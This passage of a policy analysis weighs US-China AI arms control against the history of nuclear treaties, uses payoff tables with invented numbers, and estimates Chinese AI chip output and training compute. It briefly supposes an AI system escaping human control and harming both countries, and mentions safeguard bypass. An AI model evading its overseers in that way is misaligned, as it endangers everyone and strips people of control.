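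Chinese policy on open models is mixed. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though The Wire China notes that he also warned about AI's advance. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes China moving toward keeping the most capable models closed and available only to approved users. China could easily adapt its existing review of AI-generated content to enforce this, the article adds, and Beijing would then be doing much of what Mallaby wants without a treaty. One motive is the fear that the United States would use these models to attack Chinese networks. Because that fear concerns the United States rather than third countries, it could lead to the same restrictions, but they would last only as long as Beijing thought they helped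 it against Washington.

American companies are another obstacle. In July 2026, 25 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. No comparable industry opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, because there was no commercial market for finished nuclear weapons.

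Control over allies matters differently for AI, because companies rather than governments publish most models. Beijing can probably order Moonshot or Alibaba to keep a model closed. McGuire expects a US ban on open models to raise First Amendment questions, so Washington would have more trouble. Each government would also have to deal with developers elsewhere. The French company Mistral publishes open-weight models, so Washington would need the French government's agreement, and in 1975 France agreed only in exchange for a veto. China has even less influence over other countries. Its one formal defence treaty is with North Korea, and it cannot offer most of its AI customers the kind of protection that kept West Germany from building a nuclear bomb.

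The number of suppliers depends on what the two powers want to restrict. Few companies make advanced chips, just as few countries made reactors and enrichment equipment in 1975. Models are much easier to copy. A Just Security article argues that restriction is unlikely to work when people on every continent download, adapt and share open models. Anyone who already has Kimi K3 can keep it. An agreement would therefore have to apply to future models, and it would be useful only while few laboratories could train models much more dangerous than those already public.

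Even a small group of suppliers can fail to cooperate if they are competing for customers. Eliza Gheorghe, an international-relations scholar, argues that such competition spread nuclear technology in the 1950s, and that the open market of those years played a key part in India's nuclear programme. AI today looks more like that market than like the London talks. Chinese companies give away capable models, which wins them users and influence abroad, and Huawei has looked for buyers for its AI chips in the Middle East and South-East Asia. The American government is promoting exports of American AI for similar reasons.

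A ban on open models would also hurt China more. Its companies lead in them, while American companies earn most of their AI revenue from models they keep on their own servers. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) still considers open models a good place to begin, because both sides have an interest in them and can check compliance technically. But it also notes that the two sides trust each other so little that either may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect a safety rule that suited American companies. Relief from chip controls would be one way to compensate China, which may be the best argument for including it in Mallaby's deal.

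### Whether China has to be an equal

If Nuti is right about parity, Washington and Beijing may not cooperate until each feels equally exposed to the other. The dates fit his view fairly well. The 1963 approach failed when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, the treaty came as the Soviet Union was closing the gap, and the London talks followed SALT I, which recognised a rough balance. But the United States also gave up the multilateral force between 1963 and 1968, which removed Moscow's main objection. Parity may have encouraged that concession, but a leading power could make a similar one before its rival catches up.

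The Soviet Union exported little nuclear technology in 1975, but it mattered to nuclear export controls because it could have sold to countries that other suppliers turned away. China is already in that position with open models. It does not need as much compute as the United States to undermine an American restriction, because a single Chinese laboratory could do so by publishing a sufficiently dangerous model.

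The United States and its allies can restrict third countries' access to advanced chips without Beijing as long as China has few to spare. They would need Chinese cooperation if China's factories could meet demand at home and also export tens of thousands of H100-equivalents a year, about enough for another country to build one large training cluster. Joint restraint on models requires neither parity nor Chinese self-sufficiency in chips, but joint restraint on chips becomes worth negotiating only as China approaches self-sufficiency in chips of roughly H100 quality, with that surplus to export.

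McGuire is right that such cooperation could coexist with intense competition, as it did in 1977, but rivalry can also weaken it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is now eroding the nuclear regime that superpower cooperation built.

### The objection from third countries

Most governments would have no say in an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and many would see it as a monopoly, as they did the nuclear rules. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep weapons it denied to everyone else. China also denounced the treaty for years as a superpower scheme to keep a nuclear monopoly, so its diplomats would know the objection well. The nuclear exporters published their guidelines in 1978 partly to dispel poorer countries' suspicion of a "secret cartel",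 but the complaint persisted.

The objection may be stronger for AI. Few countries needed a bomb to develop their economies, but almost all want AI for ordinary purposes. An open model is also the cheapest way to have AI that no foreign company or government can switch off. Mallaby wants somebody to be able to switch a model off when hackers use it, but a government in Brazil or Indonesia might fear that, during a dispute, Washington or Beijing would switch off the models its hospitals and ministries use.

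If Coe and Vaynman are right, this is a practical problem as well as a moral one. The two powers could coerce a few holdouts, but not dozens of governments that saw no benefit in the rule. They would have to offer enough for most states to comply willingly. A narrow rule would help, such as one covering only open models that could seriously assist with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It would also help to publish the rule's tests, give other governments a role in applying them, and offer supply guarantees that neither power could cancel at will.

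The Non-Proliferation Treaty also obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and its other members have complained ever since about the slow progress. Mallaby's proposal places no equivalent limit on the United States and China. Both could keep building more powerful models privately while telling others not to publish theirs. Third countries would have good reason to demand limits on the two leaders, and those demands would turn joint restraint into a first step toward mutual limits.

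## Whether the aim is a lead over China or lower risk for both

Third countries may want the United States and China to limit their own AI, but each government will decide according to its own aims. A government may seek relative advantage, which means staying as far ahead of its rival as possible, or mutual risk reduction, which means lowering dangers that both countries face even if that shrinks its lead. People with different aims can disagree about policy even when they agree on every fact about chips.

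McGuire wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that a bigger lead is always better than a smaller one. If export controls stopped working, someone with this aim would look for another way to keep the lead, such as building American data centres faster, and would not see the failure as a reason to sign a treaty. The MIRI researchers, who want to lower the risk for both countries, favour mutual limits now, while the controls still hold China back. Because the two sides have different aims, evidence about how well the controls work can settle only part of the dispute.

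### The two aims in numbers

Suppose that the United States and China each choose either to limit their AI development or to race, and that a lead in AI permanently decides which country dominates. The table below gives each country's percentage chance of becoming the dominant power, with the American chance first. The numbers are invented.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 55, 45 | 20, 80 |
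| **United States races** | 90, 10 | 70, 30 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Its chance is 90 percent instead of 55 if China limits itself, and 70 percent instead of 20 if China races. China also does better by racing in either case, so both race. A treaty limiting both would raise China's chance from 30 to 45 percent and lower the United States' chance from 70 to 55 percent, so China would prefer it and the United States would refuse.

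Changing the treaty's terms would not help. Each pair of numbers adds up to 100, so a treaty that improves one country's chance must reduce the other's by the same amount. Suppose that denial weakens and the American chance in a race drops from 70 to 60. The United States still refuses a treaty that gives it 55. If the American chance drops to 50, the United States wants the treaty, but China refuses because its own chance is 50 if it races and only 45 if it signs. Denial is worth whatever it adds to the American chance, and the two governments never want limits at the same time.

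The next table adds a shared danger to the previous numbers. If either country races, there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds an unsafe system that ruins both and leaves each with zero. This halves every number except those for the case in which both limit themselves.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 55, 45 | 10, 40 |
| **United States races** | 45, 5 | 35, 15 |

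Both countries now prefer mutual limits to a race. The United States wants the treaty even though denial works as well as before. Neither country gains by cheating, but each still does better to race if it expects the other to race. Each therefore needs good evidence of what the other is doing. Denial remains a useful fallback if China races anyway.

The result depends on a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, which is high. Below about 21 percent, the United States still prefers the race. Between about 21 and 44 percent, both countries want the treaty, but at least one would gain by secretly breaking it, so the treaty needs strong verification. These thresholds hold if a catastrophe is no worse than certain defeat. If the American government considered a catastrophe much worse, and scored it at minus 100 instead of zero, it would want the treaty once the chance passed about 9 percent.

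The rival's intentions matter as well as the technology. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021), the Chinese security scholar Wu Riqiang writes that if the rival wants to expand whatever the consequences, the contest is zero-sum and confrontation is the best choice. If the rival only wants to keep what it has, he argues, an arms build-up starts a needless race. He adds that intentions are the hardest thing to judge, and that governments tend to be too pessimistic about a rival's capabilities as well as its intentions. In 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles the next year, but satellites then showed that it had between 10 and 25.

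### How far ahead American models are

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones vary. In April 2026, Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by "several months or more" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months and cited export controls and an American crackdown on distillation among the causes (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

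Test scores suggest that the gap was closing, at least until the autumn. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put China's shortfall at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. These percentages can mislead, because a test that has become too easy no longer separates the best models. They also don't show how long China needs to catch up. Even so, none of them suggests a lead close to the 18 to 24 months that McGuire hopes for, after four years of controls.

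Chan credits more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation for China's ability to keep up. Many Chinese models, for example, save computing by using only part of their network for each piece of text. He thinks distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that Chinese labs have also made innovations of their own. China's many developers also make the American lead harder to defend. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones, so a setback at one Chinese lab may not slow the country much.

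The best argument that the lead could still grow is about scale. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest slightly more than $53 billion over three years. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China does not need to match the American total, only to have enough chips in one place for one lab to train a leading model. But it predicts that if such a model takes millions of chips by 2030, China's mix of smuggled, imported and domestic chips will fall short. The gap could therefore grow well beyond today's few months, though people have been predicting this since the controls began.

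### Whether a lead becomes lasting power

CSIS describes a common belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work, will dominate for a century. The usual reason is that AI could start to improve itself so fast that nobody else would ever catch up. Sebastian Mallaby recalled on a 2026 podcast that the head of a major American lab had told him two or three years earlier that controls only had to slow China for three or four years and then the race would be over. By 2026 the leading labs were using their own models to write much of their code, but Chinese labs were still close behind. That counts against a sudden runaway, though those three or four years have only begun to run out.

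McGuire says the Biden administration's policy never depended on the US gaining a runaway lead. He expects AI self-improvement to widen the gap with China, but thinks distillation will let China keep advancing.

According to Chan, China's government seems more focused on using AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and schools, than on reaching AGI. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Developers also download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If national power comes mostly from using AI widely, a lead of a few months in the best model is worth little.

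The lead may be worth more in a conflict. McGuire expects the side with better AI to have an advantage in cyberspace. That advantage lasts only until the rival's models catch up, unless the leader uses it to do lasting harm. The rival has reason to fear such harm, so even a temporary lead can make both sides less safe.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A leader gains time for safety work only if it slows down. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September both countries were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. Several American companies share the US lead. If one paused, another would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did, so the government would have to slow them all.

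The lead leaves time for only a short pause in any case. If a Chinese lab is four months behind and keeps its present pace, a pause of more than four months gives up the lead. In Gan's model, the pause can be somewhat longer, because a follower learns less from a leader that has stopped.

A better argument for an American lead is that American labs may be more careful. Chan cites investigations, some by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that Chinese models were weaker in basic safety features, such as resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. These findings are a good reason to prefer American models today, but they are much weaker evidence that American companies would handle far more powerful systems safely while competing with one another.

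### How much of the danger is shared

Some dangers threaten both countries, while others shift power between them. If AI helps Chinese commanders make better decisions in battle, China gains and the United States loses, so a payoff table in which the two countries' payoffs always add up to 100 fits well. But an AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries, wherever it started.

Both countries also largely share the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists. Chan describes how a skilled attacker could split requests between American and Chinese models so that no single company noticed the plan. Better safeguards in one country would help less if the other country's were weak. He recommends common safety protocols and channels for reporting suspicious use, which could reduce the risk to both countries without a cap on compute. He would still keep export controls.

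The case for a cap depends mainly on the danger of losing control, which nobody can measure. In the payoff example, the American government starts to favor a cap when it puts the probability of losing control at 21 percent, or at 9 percent if it thinks catastrophe far worse than defeat. Experts' estimates differ by more than those 12 percentage points, so two reasonable presidents could choose differently on the same evidence.

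### How Washington used SALT for advantage

The two aims overlap in practice, because a government can also use mutual limits to get ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons people have for limiting weapons: to reduce the number of weapons altogether, to restrict the kinds that reward whoever strikes first, and to restrict a dangerous rival more than their own side. American leaders mixed these reasons. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

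The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came out of a mixture of both aims. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computers would eventually produce much better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system, so they began supporting a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites they expected the United States to get.

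When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equality, and the 1972 treaty allowed each country two sites. But the Pentagon kept the right to deploy some defences, continue research and withdraw from the treaty. State Department officials thought they had permanently restricted a dangerous technology, while Laird and Packard saw a temporary limit that would hold the Soviet Union back until the United States was ready to build.

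Wu describes a similar manoeuvre over multiple-warhead missiles. Kissinger suggested that Nixon first propose broader restrictions, possibly including a ban on these missiles, to answer domestic supporters of disarmament. Kissinger added a demand for on-site inspections because he knew Moscow would reject it. The final agreements did not restrict multiple warheads.

Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders kept seeking a nuclear advantage from 1969 to 1979. They did not accept many theorists' view that more weapons gave neither superpower an advantage once each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In his view, SALT achieved little beyond very high ceilings, with the possible exception of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to Scott Sagan, a reviewer in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, Green thinks the ceilings helped Washington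 because American leaders feared that the Soviet command economy would win a contest in numbers. They therefore limited numbers but not multiple warheads or cruise missiles, in which the United States was ahead.

Sagan thinks Green underrates the influence of military bureaucracies. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw-man version of the theory, but calls the archival research revealing. Neither criticism greatly weakens the evidence that American officials saw arms control partly as a way to compete.

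A government that seeks relative advantage can therefore want mutual limits if they favour it. A cap on the number of AI chips would favour the United States, much as the caps on launchers did, because American chips are better. McGuire estimates that Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would remove that benefit.

Drawing on this history, Maurer (2021) advises the United States in *Arms Control Among Rivals* not to limit weapons in which it has a decisive advantage, at least until rivals catch up. In his view, it should seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals have the advantage in weapons it does not want to build. For compute, this would mean waiting, whereas Gan's model supports an early agreement. But Maurer is concerned with when the United States would give up least by accepting a limit, while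 Gan's model estimates how long a limit that reduces risk can last.

The rival also has to agree. Maurer notes that two governments may each expect to gain because they forecast the future differently or value different advantages. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to the United States, but it gained a stronger position near home because the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific.

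### How Chinese strategists read arms control

Many Chinese strategists see American arms control much as Maurer and Green describe it. In *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, Hiim and Trøan (2021) studied a decade of Chinese writing and found that many strategists regard American proposals as a trap to lock in US nuclear superiority and weaken China's deterrent. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, calls arms control a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages.

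American officials have encouraged this reading. In 2020 Donald Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said Washington had won such contests before and could "spend the adversary into oblivion". The Carnegie Endowment (2020) warned that such threats reinforce China's suspicion that arms control is something "imposed by the strong and accepted by the weak". McGuire's stated aim of the largest possible lead would presumably reinforce the same suspicion if Chinese officials heard it alongside a proposal to cap compute.

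McGuire makes a stronger claim, that Chinese officials blame arms control for the Soviet defeat in the Cold War. Mark Beall's Chinese counterpart hinted at something similar. But Hiim and Trøan do not report this belief, and Wu does not express it. Wu does describe American proposals that would have weakened the Soviet position, such as Ronald Reagan's plan in the early 1980s, which required large Soviet cuts while letting the United States keep modernising its own weapons.

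Wu's overall view is much more favourable to arms control. He writes that it serves partly to limit an opponent and steer competition towards one's own strengths, but that both superpowers also had a real interest in avoiding nuclear war. He thinks their long negotiations steadied the relationship even when they produced no agreement. He wants China to disclose more about its nuclear forces and to overcome its "fear and resistance" towards arms control. Wu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his article shows that a Chinese expert can read the same history as a reason to negotiate.

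Wu did not expect China to accept substantive limits soon. He advised Beijing to use the wait to design the agreement it would want, partly to gain an advantage when negotiations began. If Beijing took that advice on AI, it might propose a cap on training, where the United States leads, and leave out robots and factories, where China is strong.

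## How far China can make its own AI chips

People who argue about whether China can make its own AI chips often have different amounts in mind. Some mean enough to supply most of the chips Chinese companies buy, some mean as much computing power each year as the United States makes, and others mean enough to train one model with a particular dangerous ability. China already supplies about half of its home market, and it probably won't match American output before 2030. But it already makes far more chips than a developer would need to exceed the training limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

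### Supplying the home market

The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia had 34 percent of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28 percent (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, lists four more Chinese companies from the IDC report, with a combined 19 percent. Together with Huawei, they had 47 percent, and smaller Chinese companies would add a little. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the Chinese share above half in July.

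Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei concedes in its press release that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. IDC's figures show Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, but Huawei could have overtaken it since. The brokerage Bernstein forecast market shares of about 50 percent for Huawei and 8 percent for Nvidia for all of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Nvidia figure looks too low unless its sales collapsed after June.

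All these shares count chips without regard to their speed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), notes that IDC does not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300. Huawei's chips amount to roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would amount to about 100,000 if they were all H20s, which would already put Huawei well ahead, but about 1.7 million if they were all B200s, which would put Huawei far behind.

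Chinese chipmakers can hold a large share of the market while Chinese companies are still short of chips. When Washington restricts Nvidia's sales, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Some of the chips are also only partly Chinese. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

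### Matching American output

The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of Huawei's output. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, how many chips of each type that memory would be enough for, and the rated speed of those chips. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, or about 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

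Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 chips as follows:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM and which Huawei could build with Chinese parts;
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled;
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

The stockpile should run out this year. Epoch AI therefore also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the 950PR. On that basis, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million, so Huawei would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

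McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), reached similar percentages by a simpler method, multiplying published chip speeds by assumed production. His median case assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his aggressive case doubled those numbers. The combined computing power of Huawei's chips would be under 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 in the median case and about 4 percent in the aggressive one. The percentage would fall in 2027 in both cases.

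The number of chips has turned out closer to McGuire's aggressive case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025, which matches McGuire's deliberately generous figure and is four times what the US Commerce Department had claimed. An error that large in an official estimate is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of Chinese production. But the higher figure hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia, because Nvidia produces far more.

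These estimates also use Huawei to represent China and Nvidia to represent the United States, leaving out other Chinese designers as well as Google, Amazon and AMD. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips sold to date, of which Huawei made a little over three-quarters. Including the other Chinese designers would therefore raise Chinese output by perhaps 30 percent, leaving it still far below Nvidia's alone.

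China's total stock of computing power compares better than its chip production, because the stock includes foreign chips. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including rented and smuggled chips, or about an eighth of the world total. Huawei's output in 2026 alone would nearly equal all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count, so the Chinese-made part of the stock is growing quickly even though such chips are a small share of new world production.

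### Memory now, chip speed later

A working AI chip needs both a processor and memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits how many chips Huawei can finish. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had enough advanced capacity for Huawei to make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it could get the memory, but that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. The paper also noted that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

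HBM is hard to make because the stacked layers have to be connected vertically. China relied on foreign supplies through 2025. The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China. China's total reached about 13 million stacks, which Patel and colleagues thought was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

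Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is higher partly because Huawei redesigned half of its chips to use ordinary memory. The redesigned chip, the 950PR, can process prompts well, but its slower memory holds it back when it generates the answer. Patel and colleagues were about right on Chinese HBM, but they underestimated how many chips Huawei could make without HBM.

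Chinese production of HBM is growing from a low base. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes this will rise to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei will get 75 percent of the output at first and 65 percent later, as other Chinese designers compete for it.

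CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times what it had been a year earlier, according to Zhang. The company attributes this partly to high prices during a global memory shortage, and most of its capacity makes ordinary memory, not HBM. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026) reports that CXMT began mass production on a more advanced manufacturing process in September. CXMT is clearly expanding, but neither its revenue nor the new process shows how much HBM it makes. High prices for ordinary memory might give it a reason to convert its factories to HBM more slowly.

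As HBM becomes less scarce, the slower speed of Huawei's chips will matter more. Epoch AI separates the two causes, counting only what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of that memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the two multiplied) | almost 200 times | about 100 times |

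The Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100, and on paper it is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei made the 950's processors smaller, probably because SMIC produces fewer defective chips that way. American controls on lithography keep SMIC from printing transistors as densely as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice as high through 2030. Huawei can put more silicon in each package, but Nvidia is also doing this, and the silicon it uses is better.

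Huawei's roadmap has become more ambitious since Epoch AI made its estimates. According to Ma, the company now expects the Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than originally planned. The new chip should have twice the processing power of the 950. But Tom's Hardware lists 288 gigabytes of memory for the Ascend 960, while Epoch AI expects this year's 950DTs to have only 96. If the 960DT has 288 gigabytes, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a third as many chips. Even with each chip twice as fast, Huawei's total processing power would fall by a third. The new chips would still be more useful for some work because their memory is faster. Until HBM is more plentiful, an earlier launch is therefore weak evidence of higher total output.

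Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processors on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and does not expect to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030. Defects explain the delay, because they ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of small phone chips work, only about 12 percent of very large AI chips would work at the same defect density. Both layers of a stack have to work, so about half of stacked phone chips would succeed, but only about 1 percent of stacked AI chips would.

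Even a very successful expansion of Chinese memory production would not bring Huawei level with Nvidia by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China uses 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia makes in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation, and it depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. On this estimate, Huawei's output in 2030 would still be 14 to 20 times its output in 2026, so China could have an enormous amount of computing power while remaining far behind Nvidia.

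### How large a model China could train

To find how many operations a group of chips can perform in a training run, multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (their utilisation) and the length of the run in seconds. Huawei's output in 2026 is equal to 880,000 H100s, and an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose that the chips achieve 30 percent of their top speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

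880,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^27 operations

The 30 percent is an assumption, set lower than the 40 percent used below for Nvidia's chips because Huawei's software is less mature. At 15 percent, the result would be half as large.

No Chinese laboratory could use a year of Huawei's output for one training run, because many companies buy the chips, mostly to run models rather than train them, and half of the chips have slow memory. The next table therefore includes some smaller groups of chips. For comparison, it also includes Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by the American company xAI. McGuire called it the largest in operation in late 2025, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have roughly the same processing power as H100s.

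| Chips | H100-equivalents | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Huawei makes in 2026 | 880,000 | 30% | 2 × 10^27 |
| Only the 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 30% | 3 × 10^26 |
| One cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 50,000 | 30% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Colossus in late 2025 | 275,000 | 40% | 9 × 10^26 |

A cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips is realistic. The Chinese company Sugon opened one in July using only domestic components, according to Zhang, though its chips may be slower than the 950DT. DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 950DT chips, but it would use them to run its models, not to train them.

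The MIRI draft treaty sets a fixed limit of 10^24 operations, which Huawei's 2026 output could exceed about 2,000 times over. Fewer than 900 Ascend 950DTs could reach the limit in 90 days. That is less than half a percent of the 950DTs Huawei can build this year with Chinese HBM. To reach 10^26, a limit a hundred times higher, a laboratory would need about 86,000 of these chips. So a country with 1 percent of Nvidia's output could still break a strict treaty many times a year.

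But developers of the leading models keep using more computing, with use growing 4.2 times a year since 2018 by McGuire's estimate. If a run on Colossus represents the frontier in late 2025, the equivalent run in late 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 operations, twice what all of Huawei's 2026 chips could perform in 90 days. The equivalent run in late 2028 would need about 20 million H100-equivalents, which Huawei would take 20 years to make with Chinese HBM at its 2028 rate. That many chips may cost more than any company would spend, so the growth could well slow before then, which would give China a better chance of keeping up.

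Better algorithms help China too. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a dangerous model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^26 in a little over a year. China could then train the model on the 950DTs it now makes with Chinese HBM, even if its output never grew.

These calculations assume that the chips can complete a long training run. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips. Li and The Straits Times report that leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia's chips. This is good evidence of a software problem, but labs have less reason to solve it while they can get Nvidia's chips.

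### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

Critics think the controls have given China the chip industry they were supposed to prevent. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that Washington has handed a market worth $50 billion to Huawei. Zhang, in the Global Times, also credits the controls with speeding up China's drive toward self-sufficiency. Huang wants to sell chips and the Global Times speaks for Beijing, so both have reason to make this argument, but independent evidence supports part of it. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Chinese companies also bought years' worth of machines in advance, because Japan and the Netherlands often adopted restrictions months after the United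 States.

The controls could also improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies constantly find problems in it. Epoch AI thinks that as the controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, Huawei could begin to learn from its customers in the same way.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the controls have held Huawei back, because a memory shortage keeps it from making millions more chips. But without the controls, Huawei might not have sold those chips, because Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's instead. Some of the demand for Huawei's Ascend chips exists only because Washington restricts the alternatives.

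The two sides are partly talking about different rules. Controls on finished chips give Huawei customers, while controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them. A government could in principle keep the controls on machines and memory but sell China finished chips, which would give Chinese buyers less reason to buy from Huawei. But those sales would immediately add a large amount of computing power in China. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

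Beijing might not let the American chips in anyway. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal to import H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That explanation looks less likely now that Beijing has blocked the better H200 too, perhaps to keep customers for Huawei. If Beijing is protecting Huawei, selling more American chips would slow Huawei less than the critics hope, and the controls on machines and memory would matter more.

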